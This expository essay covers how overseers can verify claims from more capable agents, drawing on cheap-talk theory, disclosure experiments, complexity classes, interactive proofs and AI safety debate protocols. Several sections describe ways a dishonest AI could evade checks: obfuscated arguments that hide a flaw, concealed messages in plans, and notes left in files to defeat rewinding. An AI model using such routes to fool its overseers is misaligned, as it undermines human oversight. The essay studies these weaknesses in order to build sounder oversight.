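Everything so far assumes that an agent can keep quiet but can't lie. Economists call claims that are free to make and can't be verified "cheap talk". If agents that all want the highest possible estimate could say anything they liked, those with a 1 would claim a 5 as readily as those with a 5. The overseer would have to ignore the claim and keep its estimate at 3.

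She can learn something if the agent's interests are close enough to hers, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the agent wants her estimate to be 10 points above the truth. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal estimate. In the most informative equilibrium, the agent reports only whether quality is above or below 30. She estimates 15 after "below" and 65 after "above". When quality is exactly 30, the agent would like an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either report.

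Asking for more detail wouldn't help. If she asked the agent for three categories, it would sometimes gain by claiming a better one than the true one. If it wanted her estimate to be 25 or more points too high, even a two-category report would be useless. When she can't check the agent's reasons, she can therefore learn only as much from them as the two parties' shared interests allow, however long the explanation is.

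According to *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), whether a stronger agent has reason to resist being made to prove what it says depends on the preferences of the parties. In some cases the sender does better in every equilibrium with verifiable messages than in any with cheap talk, and in others the reverse is true.

Most explanations mix verifiable and unverifiable statements. A radiologist can check a surgeon's claim that a scan shows a tumour, but there may be no way to check her claim that she has no financial interest in operating. A certificate, such as the two factors of 8,051, is fully verifiable. If the overseer knows that the agent could have produced a certificate, she can safely draw conclusions from its absence.

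### A laboratory test

Unravelling also depends on overseers being suspicious enough of silence. If they give silent agents too much credit, agents with poor reasons can gain by staying silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are suspicious enough in a game almost identical to the one with five grades. The figures below come from the 2018 revision of the working paper (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015).

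The experiment had 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed from round to round. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number in steps of one half. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Everyone knew these rules, so a receiver who saw a blank screen knew the sender had chosen to say nothing.

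Some participants kept one role throughout, and others drew a new role at random each round. One group received feedback after every round, including the true number and the receiver's guess.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
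| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Theory predicts that every sender with a 2 or more will report it. In practice, most senders reported a 3 or more, but fewer than half reported a 2. Without feedback, senders were right to hide a 2, because receivers who saw nothing guessed about 2.25 on average, roughly half a point above the true average of the hidden numbers. Senders also knew roughly what receivers guessed when a number was hidden. When the experimenters asked them afterwards, senders in fixed roles put the average guess at 2.27, almost exactly the actual figure.

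Receivers had little trouble with numbers they could see, but they misjudged how often senders reported them. In the two groups without feedback, they thought that about 27% of senders had reported their 2s, when 42% had, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore assumed that too many of the unreported numbers were decent ones. Even people who had played as senders and hidden their own low numbers made this mistake.

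Multiplying the stakes by ten didn't significantly reduce receivers' losses. Telling them after the 45 rounds how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number didn't either. Feedback on each round did help. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the sender stayed silent, close to the true average of 1.46. Those without feedback still guessed between 0.4 and 0.6 too high.

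This matters for oversight because overseers often don't get such feedback. A patient whose surgeon won't explain an operation may never learn whether there was a good reason for it. The participants' task was also easier than most overseers', since they knew that every sender was able to speak. A far more capable agent may be unable to explain its reasons, which gives an overseer more grounds for interpreting its silence generously. It isn't clear that she would make larger mistakes, though. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, mention two earlier experiments in which some senders might have had no information, and the results broadly matched the theory.

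### Silence about one thing among several

Farina and Leccese repeated the game, without feedback, with 60 University of Maryland students and got very similar results. Senders with a 1 reported it 6% of the time, compared with 29% for a 2 and 95% for a 5. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed that the number was 2.25 on average, but the true average was about 1.8.

Farina and Leccese then tested a possible reason why receivers are too generous. To interpret silence, a receiver has to imagine each number the sender might have had and work out whether the sender would have reported it. People are often bad at reasoning about hypothetical cases like these, but do better when something draws their attention to them. Farina and Leccese therefore gave another 60 students a version with two numbers, in which the sender could report both, one or neither. A receiver who sees a 5 next to a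 blank has an obvious hint that the missing number is worse.

Senders expected receivers to guess lower for a withheld number when the other was reported (1.75) than when both were withheld (1.97). They also reported 1s and 2s twice as often as senders who had a single number (33% of the time, compared with 17%). Yet in more than a third of rounds they reported only one number, nearly always to hide the lower one.

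The receivers overestimated withheld numbers, guessing 2.58 on average when the true average was only about 1.9. Their guesses were higher than in the simple game, even though they could see that the sender was choosing what to show. The engineer who kept quiet about the cracked pier would be relying on the same mistake. The overseer can guard against it by listing beforehand the questions an honest agent should be able to answer, and treating each one left unanswered as a separate case of withholding.

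People can learn from experience to correct the mistake, but they may not apply the lesson in other settings. Farina and Leccese cite a study of American streetcar companies in the 1890s, which found that disclosure increased as people learned. But Jin and colleagues note that when an experiment by Li and Schipper varied the range of possible numbers, participants struggled to apply what they had learned with one range to another.

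## Complexity theory on exactly stated claims

An overseer needs to know which claims have certificates before interpreting a missing one. Complexity theorists study this question for claims exact enough for a computer to check.

### Certificates and the class NP

Complexity theorists work with yes-or-no questions about an input, such as "is this number composite?" A composite number is the product of two smaller whole numbers. For 8,051 the answer is yes, and the certificate is the pair 83 and 97. Someone without the pair could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn and would find 83 on the twenty-third attempt.

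A question belongs to the class NP if all its yes answers have certificates of this kind. There must be a fixed checking procedure V that takes an input x and a certificate w. If the answer for x is yes, V accepts some w. If the answer is no, V rejects every w. The length of w and the running time of V must also be polynomial in the length of x, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of it, such as its square or cube. Such a check has perfect completeness and a false-pass rate of zero.

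The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Most computer scientists think that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. If they are wrong, an overseer with the right algorithm could find certificates herself and might not need a stronger agent to supply them. Checking a certificate is sound either way, since 83 times 97 is 8,051 whether or not P equals NP.

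A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show her how hard any particular task is either. Computers can quickly tell that a large number is composite without finding its factors, so that question is in P. Finding the factors seems much harder. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them, which is practically impossible even though checking an answer takes a split second.

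### Claims that nothing better exists

Suppose a delivery firm's software proposes a 940-kilometre round trip through twenty towns. The firm can confirm that such a route exists by adding up the distances. But the software may also claim that no route is shorter, and the route doesn't prove this. There are about 60 quadrillion possible routes, too many to check one by one. Cook remarks that when the claim is that no solution exists, it is hard to know when you have looked hard enough.

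The class co-NP contains the questions whose *no* answers have certificates. "Is every route at least 940 kilometres long?" is one of them, because a single shorter route proves that the answer is no. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ. If they do, some true claims that no better solution exists have no short certificate. Nobody has proved that NP and co-NP differ either. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because NP and co-NP would be identical if P equalled NP.

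An agent that defends an action as the best one available is making a claim of this sort. The agent may be right and still have no certificate, so the overseer can't infer much if the agent doesn't provide one.

Some of these claims do have certificates, though. A prime number has no smaller factors except 1, and Cook mentions two kinds of certificate that prove a number is prime. He also mentions linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums.

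Suppose a workshop makes gloss and matt paint and earns £1 on each litre of either. A litre of gloss needs 1 hour on the mixer and 3 hours on the mill, and a litre of matt needs 2 hours on the mixer and 1 on the mill. The mixer is free for 4 hours and the mill for 6. If the workshop makes x litres of gloss and y litres of matt, it wants to maximise x + y while keeping to two limits:

x + 2y ≤ 4 (mixer)

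3x + y ≤ 6 (mill)

An agent proposes 1.6 litres of gloss and 1.2 litres of matt, which would earn £2.80. The owner can easily check that this plan uses exactly 4 hours on the mixer and 6 on the mill. To prove that no plan earns more, the agent supplies two weights, 2/5 for the mixer and 1/5 for the mill. The owner multiplies each limit by its weight and adds the results:

2/5 (x + 2y) + 1/5 (3x + y) = x + y ≤ 2/5 × 4 + 1/5 × 6 = 2.8

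We can think of the weights as prices for machine time, 40p for an hour on the mixer and 20p for an hour on the mill. At these prices, a litre of either paint uses £1 worth of machine time, and the workshop has only £2.80 worth available. So no plan can earn more than £2.80, including plans nobody has considered.

A theorem called strong duality guarantees that weights like these exist whenever a linear programming problem has a best plan. If the workshop could make only whole litres, the guarantee would no longer hold, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every problem of that kind. An overseer who wants proof that a plan is optimal may therefore be better off stating her problem in linear form, even if that fits the facts slightly less well.

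### Asking questions instead

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In these proofs, a verifier who asks questions and tolerates a small chance of error can check some claims that have no known short certificate.

A standard example uses networks, which mathematicians call graphs. Two railway maps without station names are isomorphic (the same network drawn differently) if we can match up their stations so that lines join the same pairs on both. Such a matching is a certificate that the maps are isomorphic. Claiming that they are not isomorphic means claiming that no matching works, and nobody knows a short certificate that always proves this.

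Suppose a prover claims that the maps are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, redraws it with the stations shuffled at random, and asks the prover which map she started from. If the maps are different networks, a capable enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network, the redrawn map is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten.

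The verifier ends up almost certain that the networks differ, but she doesn't learn how they differ or get an explanation she could follow. The method works only if she keeps the coin toss secret. A prover with access to her computer could see which map she chose and pass every round, even if the maps were identical.

Random questions can also reduce her work on claims that she could check without help. Suppose a bakery asks an agent how much butter and flour its two shops need. A tray of scones takes 1 kilogram of butter and 3 of flour, and a tray of pies takes 2 of butter and 4 of flour. The north shop orders 5 trays of scones and 7 of pies, and the south shop orders 6 and 8. The agent correctly reports 19 kilograms of butter and 43 of flour for the north shop, and 22 kilograms of butter for the south shop. But it reports 51 kilograms of flour for the south shop, which needs 50.

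Mathematicians call this calculation a matrix product, and in the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check one. The baker tosses a coin for each shop to decide whether to include it. She adds up the included shops' orders, works out the ingredients for the combined order, and compares them with the sum of the agent's figures for the same shops. If she includes both shops, the combined order is 11 trays of scones and 15 of pies, which need 93 kilograms of flour. The agent's figures add up to 94, so at least one of them is wrong.

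This catches any wrong set of figures at least half the time. If one shop's figures are wrong, then however the coins land for the other shops, including that shop changes the discrepancy between the totals, so they can't match both with and without it. After twenty repetitions with new tosses, wrong figures have less than a one in a million chance of passing, if the agent had to commit to them before the first toss.

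With a thousand each of shops, products and ingredients, the ordinary full calculation would take a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds' check takes a million, plus some additions. It is also far more likely to catch a single error than spot checks like those on the conference schedule. A spot check of one figure in this table would have only a one in a million chance of finding the error, while each round of Freivalds' check combines about half of the table.

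### How far questioning can go

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol that makes an error show up almost everywhere in this way, which lets a verifier check a count she could never carry out herself.

An alarm with two switches, a and b, sounds if at least one is on. If 1 means on and 0 means off, the expression a + b − ab equals 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 when it doesn't. Its values for the four settings add up to 3, the number of settings that sound the alarm. Suppose the prover claims that the number is 4. Both parties do their arithmetic using remainders after division by 101, so they only deal with 101 numbers.

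The verifier asks the prover to add up the expression over b = 0 and b = 1 and send her the result as a formula in a. The true formula is a + 1, which equals 1 when a is 0 and 2 when a is 1, so the correct total is 3. To defend its claim of 4, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 2a + 1. The verifier then picks a random value for a between 0 and 100, say 7. The false formula gives 15 and the true one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend another false total by sending a formula in b, which must also be false. The verifier picks a random value for b, works out a + b − ab herself and compares the result with the value the prover's formula gives.

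No switch has a position 7, but the expression still has a value there. Two different straight lines share at most one point, so the prover has at most 2 chances in 101 of escaping detection. Fifty switches would have more than a million billion settings, but the verifier would need only fifty rounds and a much larger number in place of 101.

Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions whose yes answers a verifier can check in polynomial time by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is far larger than either. One question in PSPACE is whether a chess player on a board of any size can force a win in no more moves than the board has squares.

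So a master who plans twenty moves ahead could in principle use an interactive proof to show a novice that she has a forced win. If he instead checked her answer to every possible reply, with about thirty replies at each move, he would go through more than 10²⁹ lines of play. The interactive proof would spare him nearly all of this work.

The theorem assumes that the claim is exact. "I can force checkmate within twenty moves" is exact, but "this gives me a better endgame" is not. The theorem also assumes that the verifier follows the procedure without error. One slip can make her reject a true claim, as with the conference schedule. A computer can carry out the steps for her if she can state the claim in a form it can use.

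The prover in the theorem also has unlimited computing power. To answer honestly, the master would have to compute sums over every line of play, which no person or existing computer could do. This doesn't affect soundness, because the protocol catches false claims by any prover, strong or weak. But a real agent may know a correct answer and still be unable to prove it through the protocol.

A verifier can check even more if she questions two provers who can't communicate with each other. In 1990 László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that she can check yes answers this way for every question whose yes answers have certificates of up to exponential length, even when the certificates are too long for her to read. The provers may agree on their story beforehand, so two copies of one AI model would work, as long as they can't exchange messages once the questions begin.

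### Whether checking is easier than finding

AI researchers disagree about whether these results support the more general hope that people can safely delegate work to AI because checking it is easier than doing it. Everyday cases seem to support it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but you can quickly see whether it works.

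Jan Leike, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, made this hope part of a research plan. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, so people could let AI systems do much of the research on AI safety and concentrate on evaluating it. He cites NP, but also sports fans who can tell which team is winning and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could never build.

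Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on about 62% of them. The reviews therefore contain some information, but the agreement shows only that reviewers have similar standards, not that the papers they accept are correct or that they would notice an author who was trying to fool them. Leike warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate.

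John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks that intuitions drawn from NP are misleading. He points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. His example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

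A commenter on the post replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. If she can't tell whether a program halts, she can say "try again", just as she could ask for a taller pile of sand if she wasn't sure the first one counted as tall. Another commenter argued that verifying a claim means checking a proof of it, and that the program in Wentworth's example came without a proof.

These replies are convincing when the stronger agent has to supply the certificate. An agent that wants its program to be easy to check can write a loop that counts down from 100 and stops at zero. The overseer loses some completeness, because she will reject good programs that nobody can prove will halt. One famous program starts with a positive whole number. It halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The program has halted for every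 number anyone has tried, but mathematicians have not proved that it always will. An agent with a good use for it would have to find a different program, just as Nguyen's experts would give up methods they couldn't justify to outsiders.

Saying "try again" also gives a dishonest agent another chance. If each bad reason has an independent 1% chance of passing the check, an agent that submits a hundred of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated attempts are harmless if the false-pass rate is zero, as it is for factors, but dangerous if the check is a reviewer's opinion. A commenter on an earlier proposal by Leike, in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects research that fools them.

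### Flaws, secrets and refrigerators

Software is a clearer example of where asking for certificates helps. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says confirming a bug that someone else has pointed out is much easier than finding it. The first commenter on Wentworth's post makes the same point about security holes and adds that anyone who claims to have found one can prove it by breaking into the system, which makes a working attack a certificate that the code is flawed.

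The claim that code has no flaws is of the harder kind, like the claim that no route is shorter. A third commenter asks how it would help if an AI kept pointing out problems, when people need a reason to believe that none are left. It would help somewhat. If the AI is good at finding flaws and gains by reporting them, its failure to find more is evidence that few remain. Unlike a certificate, though, this evidence depends on the AI's ability and motives.

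Leike's own exceptions come from cryptography. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a block of scrambled data is such a picture. This exception largely disappears if whoever encrypted the picture has to prove what it is, because they can hand over the key. Likewise, someone who made a number by multiplying two large primes can supply the primes. The problem returns when an agent wants to hide something. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of a plan that may contain a secret message. An agent that has hidden a message can prove that it is there, but an honest agent may not be able to prove that there is none.

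Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he tries to identify his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. His best guess is that Christiano expects delegation to AI to work because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth disagrees, citing the things in his own house. He says that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that customers don't notice.

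One commenter on the essay had the opposite experience, and usually learned of clever features in popular products that he or she would never have thought of. Wentworth's household goods are also weak evidence against checking certificates, because shops seldom have to provide any. Leike makes a similar point with food supplements. Customers can't measure what is in a pill, so poor products flood the market, but a manufacturer could pay an independent laboratory to test them. Testing would help with faults that customers know to ask about. Wentworth worries more about the faults they don't know to ask about, which stay hidden if the seller only has to answer the customer's own questions.

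Wentworth has a similar worry about hiring a contractor to write part of an app. The contractor sends back a large amount of C code, and Wentworth wants to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. In principle, the contractor could supply a formal proof, and AI systems have begun to write proofs that computers can check. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the code should do. Wentworth says that writing this statement would be at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would still be suspicious of the proof's assumptions.

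This objection still applies if Wentworth demands certificates. If the contractor also writes the statement to be certified, Wentworth has to check that it matches what he meant. How much work the certificate saves him depends on the task. "The output list contains the same items as the input, in alphabetical order" is a short statement of what even a very complicated sorting program should do, but nobody has a comparably short statement of what makes an app pleasant to use.

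### From an exact claim to a good reason

Wentworth also considers an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him, judged by his long-term values. He says he couldn't check the proof, because even if each step followed from the one before, it would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct.

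A commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting the switch settings that sound an alarm may take impossibly long, but we can define the answer exactly and describe a slow way to find it. Nobody can do that for the best refrigerator, and a faster computer or a cleverer protocol wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in stating the problem.

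The paint workshop example has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The two weights prove that no plan earns more than £2.80 under the stated limits. They don't show that the mill will be free for six hours, or that the owner cares only about this week's earnings. If she also wants to keep a loyal customer who buys only matt paint, the agent's plan may be a bad one even though its certificate is valid.

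An exact claim can also be impossible to check because the facts are missing. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who build a product that works only if all of them do their jobs correctly. The product fails, and one worker wonders whether his part was to blame. His question has a definite answer, but nobody can find it without an expensive investigation. If an agent explained the failure in detail, its explanation would be no easier to check unless the agent also supplied evidence about the parts.

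Most reasons for acting combine claims of these kinds. A surgeon may recommend removing a tumour from a patient's throat because it has grown by a centimetre since the last scan, because patients who have the operation live longer, and because a longer life is worth the risk of losing her voice. Another doctor can measure the tumour on both scans. Survival records can support the second claim, if someone has kept them and compared similar patients. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the patient's judgment, which a checking procedure can collect from her but cannot derive from the scans or records.

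## Complexity theory on explanations that rest on human judgment

Many explanations, like the throat surgeon's advice, include steps that no formula can settle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI model learning to draft long legal contracts. Whether a passage is correct depends on human judgment, and paying a lawyer to read an entire contract to grade one draft would be too expensive.

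Complexity theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but cannot look inside. Nobody can write down a formula for what she approves, but the claim "The lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses" is still either true or false, and asking her about each clause would settle it. The overseer wants to settle it while consulting the oracle far fewer than 1,000 times. The oracle could also be a laboratory test or a web search.

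### Why one prover is not enough

The method behind IP = PSPACE doesn't help her, because it needs a formula. In the alarm example, the verifier could set a switch to "position 7" because the expression for the wiring, a + b − ab, has a value there. Suppose instead that the alarm sounds whenever a lawyer thinks it should. The lawyer has an opinion about each of the four real settings, but none about position 7. Without those extra values, one false answer no longer causes errors almost everywhere, and the verifier has to check the settings one by one to find it.

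A result relativizes if it stays true when both parties can consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues quote researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) who think a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

Some oracles have values between the real cases. Chen and colleagues show that if an oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to ask it only one question, at a random point. A programmer can put any database into this form, but a lawyer can judge only actual clauses, not points between them.

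A cleverer protocol won't close the gap completely. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no protocol with a single prover works for every computation that consults an oracle, if the verifier is to do much less work than the computation itself takes. (ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed.)

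Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, illustrate the hard case with a search for a drug that passes every test. Suppose a company claims that its molecule passes all 1,000 laboratory tests, when in fact the molecule fails one. The company can say exactly what it would have said if the molecule had passed, so a prospective partner will notice the lie only if she runs that test herself. If she runs 100 tests chosen at random, she has a 90% chance of missing the one that fails.

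In the theorem, the result of one test gives no information about the others. But a lawyer who approves one confidentiality clause will probably approve a similar one. The theorem therefore rules out a protocol that works for every oracle, but not protocols that assume something about the oracle, the conclusion or the agents.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and assumed that one of the two is telling the truth.

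Suppose one model claims that a procedure of a trillion steps, some of which are human judgments, ends in yes, and its opponent claims it ends in no. The first model states what the procedure has worked out by the halfway point. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by consulting the oracle at most once. Nobody needs a formula for the oracle, so the method relativizes. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE this way.

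The opponent has to know which half contains the mistake, so it may have to carry out all trillion steps. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2024 with a version called doubly-efficient debate, in which both models need only a feasible amount of computation. Chen and colleagues list three remaining assumptions: that the models have the right incentives to debate, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last especially worrying. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true on every subject. If both models would gain from the same falsehood, the judge might have no dispute to settle.

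Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can choose among true arguments to serve some other aim, even when the right side wins.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* on debates with human debaters and judges. Some of the problems that arose had solutions. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous term and settle on its meaning only after hearing the objection. Cross-examination deals with this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that hasn't heard the objection, so the debater can't change its definition without contradicting the copy.

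They had no solution to another problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two different 1,000-digit primes. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to that number's square root into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. If all million claims were true, the number would be prime. Exactly one is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding the factors, which is practically impossible. If the opponent has to attack one range, it will almost certainly pick one where the debater is right. Splitting that range further doesn't help, because all the smaller claims will also be true.

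In this case the judge could run one of the quick tests that show a number is composite. Most questions have no such test. An honest opponent may have good reason to think a conclusion is false, such as long experience of similar cases, but be unable to identify the faulty step. It can say there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. A judge who always believed this objection would have to reject every long argument, and one who always ignored it would accept the obfuscated ones.

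### Why smaller steps did not cure the problem

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why debaters may be unable to split an argument into steps simple enough for a person to judge and show the judge all of them. An argument that is short in a form AI models can judge may become so long in a form people can judge that no model could write it out. The debaters can then explore only one path through it, by choosing one step, splitting it into smaller steps, choosing one of those, and so on. At every split, the honest opponent again has to know where the error is.

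AISI describes the same problem in terms of computational effort. The dishonest debater's strategy takes little, but it forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem.

Showing different steps to different judges, an approach called factored evaluation, doesn't remove the difficulty either. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a judge who sees a random step has a 1% chance of seeing the bad one, and may find it plausible without the rest of the argument. If a hundred judges see one step each, the verdict on the argument depends on every one of them judging correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which William Saunders and others gave each judge a single step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

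Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might be an important limit on both debate and iterated amplification, a method that answers a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop the requirement that the opponent find the error. One model, the prover, still splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and the prover has to show that some of the probabilities are wrong.

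In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the million claims a one-in-a-million chance of being false. For nearly every range, the estimate is then 99.9999% when the correct probability is 100%, a difference too small for the prover to win on. The estimate is badly wrong only for the range that contains the factor, and the prover would refute its own argument by pointing to that range. The estimator can therefore resist a false claim without knowing where the flaw is.

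But it could use the same trick against a true one. Suppose the number were prime. If the estimator treated the million claims as independent and gave each a one-in-a-million chance of being false, its estimates would imply only a 37% chance that all were true, and an honest prover couldn't show that any single estimate was far off.

The protocol therefore assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can meet this condition, but a long chain that fails if any step fails does not. This stops a dishonest prover from winning with an obfuscated argument, but it sacrifices some completeness, because an honest prover whose only argument is a long chain may lose.

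### Conclusions that survive some wrong judgments

Debate in effect gives the judge a powerful ally. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object that people most need help with oversight when they don't know whether they can trust any model. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover and make an assumption about the conclusion instead.

Suppose an agent claims that a company handled most of its 10,000 customer complaints fairly, which is a matter of human judgment. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the agent would first record an answer for every complaint and send the overseer a short digital fingerprint of them, so that it can't change an answer later. It would then prove that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion. This step involves no human judgment, so existing proof methods work. Finally, the overseer would pick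 some complaints at random, have the agent reveal its answers for those, and judge the same complaints herself. She would reject the claim if any of the revealed answers was wrong.

If the company handled only 30% of the complaints fairly, the agent would have to falsify more than 20% of the answers to claim a majority. If she checks 14 random complaints, the chance that she finds no false answers is below 5%. She would need the same number of checks if there were ten million complaints.

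Chen and colleagues call a conclusion ε-robust if it stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the judgments are wrong. Their protocol tests such a conclusion with 2/ε random checks, or 40 if ε is 5%. If the agent has falsified more than that fraction, it will pass all the checks at most about 14% of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers this further. If it has falsified less, the conclusion is still correct. The fingerprint depends on cryptography, so this version is sound only against agents that can't break the cryptography. They also give versions that are sound against any agent, but these take more work to check.

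They consider robustness a natural assumption. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that would change if a few of them answered differently isn't very reliable. But their contract example isn't robust if every clause has to be correct, because one wrong judgment can then make a bad contract look good.

They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but not against an agent that concentrates its lies in one place. If three lawyers judge each of 1,000 clauses, the agent needs to falsify only two of the 3,000 answers to get a bad clause through. The overseer would need about 3,000 random checks, which would save her no work.

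The protocols also require her to have a description of the whole procedure, from the individual judgments to the conclusion, even if she lacks the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an agent on a task that nobody knows how to specify, which would include much of what a chess master or a surgeon does by feel. They also leave for future work the question of which real oversight tasks are robust.

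### Signed judgments

Chiesa and colleagues need neither robustness nor an honest opponent, because they have the oracle sign its answers. If a physician digitally signs each judgment about a patient, an agent can use the signed judgments in a proof, and the overseer can confirm that they are genuine without asking the physician again. This works even if a single judgment could overturn the conclusion. The overseer has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret.

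Signatures save the overseer's time but not the physician's. In the complaints example, an AI model could predict what people would say about most of the complaints and leave the overseer to check a few. With signatures, a person would have to answer all 10,000 and sign each answer.

Signatures can also keep the evidence confidential. An employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights, without seeing the worker's medical records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, without signatures, no single-prover protocol can hide the evidence for every claim that depends on an oracle, even if the overseer spends as long checking as the original computation took. They extend the result to debate. An agent that says its reasons are confidential may therefore be right that it can't prove them without disclosing them. It could also be lying, but if an independent physician or laboratory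 can sign the evidence, the overseer can ask for a signature instead.

### Rewinding the agent

Guan and colleagues save the state of an AI model, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, which can't be done with a person. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

In this protocol, the model works out its whole record of judgments but doesn't send the record or a fingerprint of it. To see an entry, the overseer returns the model to the point where it had just finished the record and asks for that entry alone. A dishonest model could invent a record to suit her questions if it saw them all first. Because it sees only one at a time, it can do no better than if it had written the record down beforehand. A verifier gains a similar advantage by questioning two provers who can't communicate with each other, but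 here a single model can't communicate with its earlier self.

The protocol uses no cryptography and is sound even against a model with unlimited computing power. It still needs a robust conclusion. Guan and colleagues emphasise that it also fails if the model can store information anywhere that the overseer doesn't restore. An agent that can write to a file or post on a website could leave itself a note of the questions it has already answered.

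Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that queried their oracle between 256 and about 67 million times. The oracle was a small program that guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier, another program, typically queried it about 76 times and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. The verifier was slower than running the computation directly until the computation needed about seven million queries, but at the largest size it took an eighth as long.

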